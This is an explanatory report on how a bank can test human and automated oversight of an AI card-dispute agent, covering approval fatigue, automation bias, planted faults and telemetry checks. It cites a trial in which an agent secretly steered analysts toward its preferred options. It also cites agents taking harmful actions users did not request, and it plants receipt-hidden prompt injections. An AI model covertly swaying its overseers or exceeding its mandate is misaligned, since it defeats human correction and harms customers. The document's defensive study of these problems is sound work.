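Approval makes more sense for actions that are rare, large or hard to undo. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. The piece argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. Some regulators also doubt that a human in the loop is enough. *Regulators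 question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important.

### Thirty-five hours of alerts

The example misuse detector raises 209 alerts a week. At ten minutes each, they take about 35 hours to review, including 33 hours on the 200 false alerts. One full-time reviewer could just keep up. If alerts rose by 20%, to 251, the work would take 42 hours and a backlog would grow every week.

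Misuse alerts are only part of the workload. The 900 approvals take 45 hours, and 500 random reviews at ten minutes each take another 83. If analysts also spend ten minutes on each of 60 runs with refused calls, the total, including the alerts, is 173 hours, or more than four full-time jobs. If a bank plans staffing for the alerts alone, staff will probably rush the approvals.

The bank can reduce the review load by combining signals or removing a weak detector. It could also tell reviewers to spend five minutes on each alert instead of ten, but they might then make mistakes that are harder to notice than a backlog. Before making that change, the bank should measure how many real problems reviewers catch at each speed.

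### Approvals without review

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%.

The later article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

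Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code was not at risk. A bank employee accountable for a credit might be more careful. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to limit how many approvals one person handles. If two employees shared the card-dispute agent's 900 weekly approvals, each would decide 90 a day, compared with 18 a day if ten employees shared them.

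Approval rates can be high even when staff review carefully. Suppose 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong and staff catch 80% of those. They would reject about seven of the 900 and approve 99.2%, while staff who read nothing would approve 100%. Review times help distinguish careful review from careless review. A 300-word complaint takes more than a minute to read, so an approval within seconds suggests that nobody read it.

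Even people who read the case may defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence or their own judgement. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked.

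A common remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's answer. It didn't improve performance in this study. In the last stage, physicians who decided first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The task was narrow, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. But the result suggests a bank shouldn't count on its approvers to notice when an agent is drifting.

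A bank approver's written justification may restate the agent's reasoning rather than show independent judgement. In a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 analysts worked with an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options at each decision. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Because both options were defensible, the trial measured influence rather than error.

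Staff may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to review. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, but it could still be worth asking staff to approve the card-dispute agent's handling of a whole case instead of each tool call.

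### Rebuilding one wrong credit

Suppose a customer complains on 30 November that she has heard nothing about a $310 charge she disputed on 17 November. An examiner picks out the complaint and asks the bank to explain what happened. The bank searches for her case and follows the identifiers from one system to the next.

| Record | What the bank finds |
|---|---|
| Case system | Employee E-1427 opened case D-21950 at 10:02 and entered account A-71E3. The customer's account is A-0C94. |
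| Trace | The agent ran under configuration 31 and version 5 of the purpose statement. It read A-71E3 once. |
| Stored tool result | The transactions included no charge of $310. |
| Gateway log | The gateway allowed the credit because the account in the call matched the account in the case. |
| Ledger | Entry L-90417 shows $310 paid to A-71E3 at 10:03. |
| Mailing system | The letter went to the holder of A-71E3. |

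The employee entered the wrong account, and the agent then issued a credit without finding the disputed charge. The gateway's right-account rule couldn't detect the first error because it relied on the case system. The dashboard didn't catch the problem either, because the run didn't count as a wrong-account read and the credit promised in the letter matched one in the ledger.

The bank owes the customer $310, plus any fees or interest that the delay caused. It also has to decide whether to ask the other account holder to return the money, which that person may have spent in good faith. The letter told a stranger about the customer's purchase, so the bank's privacy staff have to assess the disclosure. The bank should record each step under the same case number, along with who authorized it and the date the customer received the money.

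The same fault may have affected people who never complained. The bank can search the 36,000 credits issued since configuration 31 began on 9 November for cases where the agent read no charge matching the dispute. If it finds 11 more, it should correct them and add the losses to the dashboard's figures for earlier weeks.

To prevent a repeat, the gateway could require every credit to cite a ledger entry that matches the shop and amount in the dispute. The card-dispute agent's reads and letters depend on the same account field as its credits, so the bank should also check that field when an employee opens the case. Knight made too narrow a fix in October 2011, after it lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It changed the system involved without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticized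 it for this after the much larger loss.

### Planting known faults

A dashboard with few alerts could mean that the agent is working well or that the monitoring is missing faults. The bank can test the monitoring by planting faults and counting how many are detected. It could create fictional customers in its live systems, with accounts that it controls, and run faulty cases through the real gateway, detectors and review queues. To test approvals, it can copy Anthropic's method and change only the proposal shown on the employee's screen, so that no credit is granted whatever the employee decides.

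The risk function should design the tests and keep the list of planted cases from the people who operate the monitoring. It should tell staff that tests happen, though not when, and remove the planted cases from the dashboard afterwards. The results for the card-dispute agent might look like this, after the bank has added the new gateway rule:

| Planted fault | Number | Alert raised or call blocked | Correct response | Median time to response |
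|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read of an unrelated account | 20 | 20 | 20 | Under 1 second |
| Credits split to avoid the $500 limit | 20 | 20 | 20 | Under 1 second |
| Wrong account entered in the case | 20 | 19 | 19 | 2 seconds |
| Instructions hidden in a receipt | 20 | 13 | 12 | 5 hours |
| False dispute to read a neighbour's file | 20 | 17 | 11 | 6 days |
| Wrong proposal sent for approval | 50 | – | 14 | None; staff missed most |
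| All telemetry cut off | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 minutes |
| Half the gateway's records lost for a day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 days |

Missed faults are included in the medians with an infinite detection time. The median for just the 11 false disputes that reviewers handled correctly might be only two days, but using that figure would reward the bank for missing the difficult cases.

Measuring alerts and responses separately shows where to improve. The detector flagged 17 of the 20 false disputes, and reviewers recognized 11 of those 17. The bank would catch about 65% with a perfect detector and the same reviewers, but 85% with the same detector and perfect reviewers. The bank should therefore improve reviews first, perhaps by showing reviewers whether the customer had contacted the bank. With only 20 tests, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%, so small changes between quarters mean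 little.

Staff rejected only 28% of the 50 wrong proposals. Suppose they decided 15 within 30 seconds and rejected one of those, and took longer over the other 35 and rejected 13. Staff did better when they took longer, but they still missed 63%. The bank shouldn't treat approval as a strong control for this agent until the rejection rate improves, and could meanwhile have a program check the evidence behind each proposal.

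Planted faults only cover problems that someone imagined, and a team can tune its detectors to those faults. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, guarded against such tuning when it tested Anthropic's automated check with synthetic attacks. It shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve the check, then retested the check on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A bank can keep some planted faults secret from the team that adjusts the detectors, and write new ones after each real incident.

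The bank should also practise stopping the agent. It could give the order at a busy time, without warning, and measure the time until the last credit posts. If a credit posts 12 minutes later because it was waiting in an approval queue, the stop order doesn't cover that queue.

### Cutting the feed and rebuilding random runs

Because a telemetry failure can make the agent look better, the bank should disconnect the feed on purpose and see whether anyone notices. One possible alarm goes off when no runs arrive for five minutes. At an average of two a minute, the chance of an empty five-minute period is:

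```
e^(-10) = 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000
```

A week has 2,016 five-minute periods, so false alarms would occur about once every 11 weeks if disputes arrived at a steady rate. If the rate fell to one every five minutes at night, 37% of the night-time periods would be empty. A heartbeat is more reliable. The recording software sends a short signal every minute, even when there are no runs, and a separate system raises the alarm if the signals stop.

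A heartbeat wouldn't reveal a partial failure, because the signals continue even when half the records are missing. In the table above, the bank found that fault only when it compared the gateway's records with the ledger at the end of the week. Running the same comparison every hour would cut the delay from days to about an hour. The bank should also test the monitoring under heavy traffic. When trading volumes were high and accurate reports mattered most, Knight's risk monitor fell behind and produced inaccurate ones.

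Internal audit can test the records by using them to rebuild a random sample of runs. It should choose the runs from the case system, because a sample of traces would miss any run that left no trace. For each run, the auditor tries to establish who started it, which files the agent opened, what it did, which rules applied and what the customer received. Suppose the auditor can fully rebuild 27 of 30 runs. Two lack the documents the agent retrieved, and one has an approval with no opening time. The success rate is 90%, but with so few runs the true rate could be between about 73% and 98%. The auditor should also record how long each run took to rebuild, since an examiner may want the answer within days.

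### Whether monitoring reduces harm

A bank could catch most planted faults and still do little to protect customers, for example if it responded too late. The closest evidence about harm comes from coding. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved its actions, and in 2.4% of those that used an automated check.

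The difference is encouraging for automated checks, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier tasks. A language model graded the harm, and the company was studying its own product. The study also compared only two kinds of oversight, so it can't show how much harm either prevents relative to none, let alone in a bank.

A bank could get better evidence on a new check by applying it at first to a random half of disputes. Reviewers who don't know which half a case came from would grade the outcomes, and the bank would compare the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong outcomes from 4% to 3%, it would need to review about 5,300 cases in each group. At 500 reviews a week across both groups, that would take about 21 weeks. Any change to the agent during that time would have to apply to both groups.
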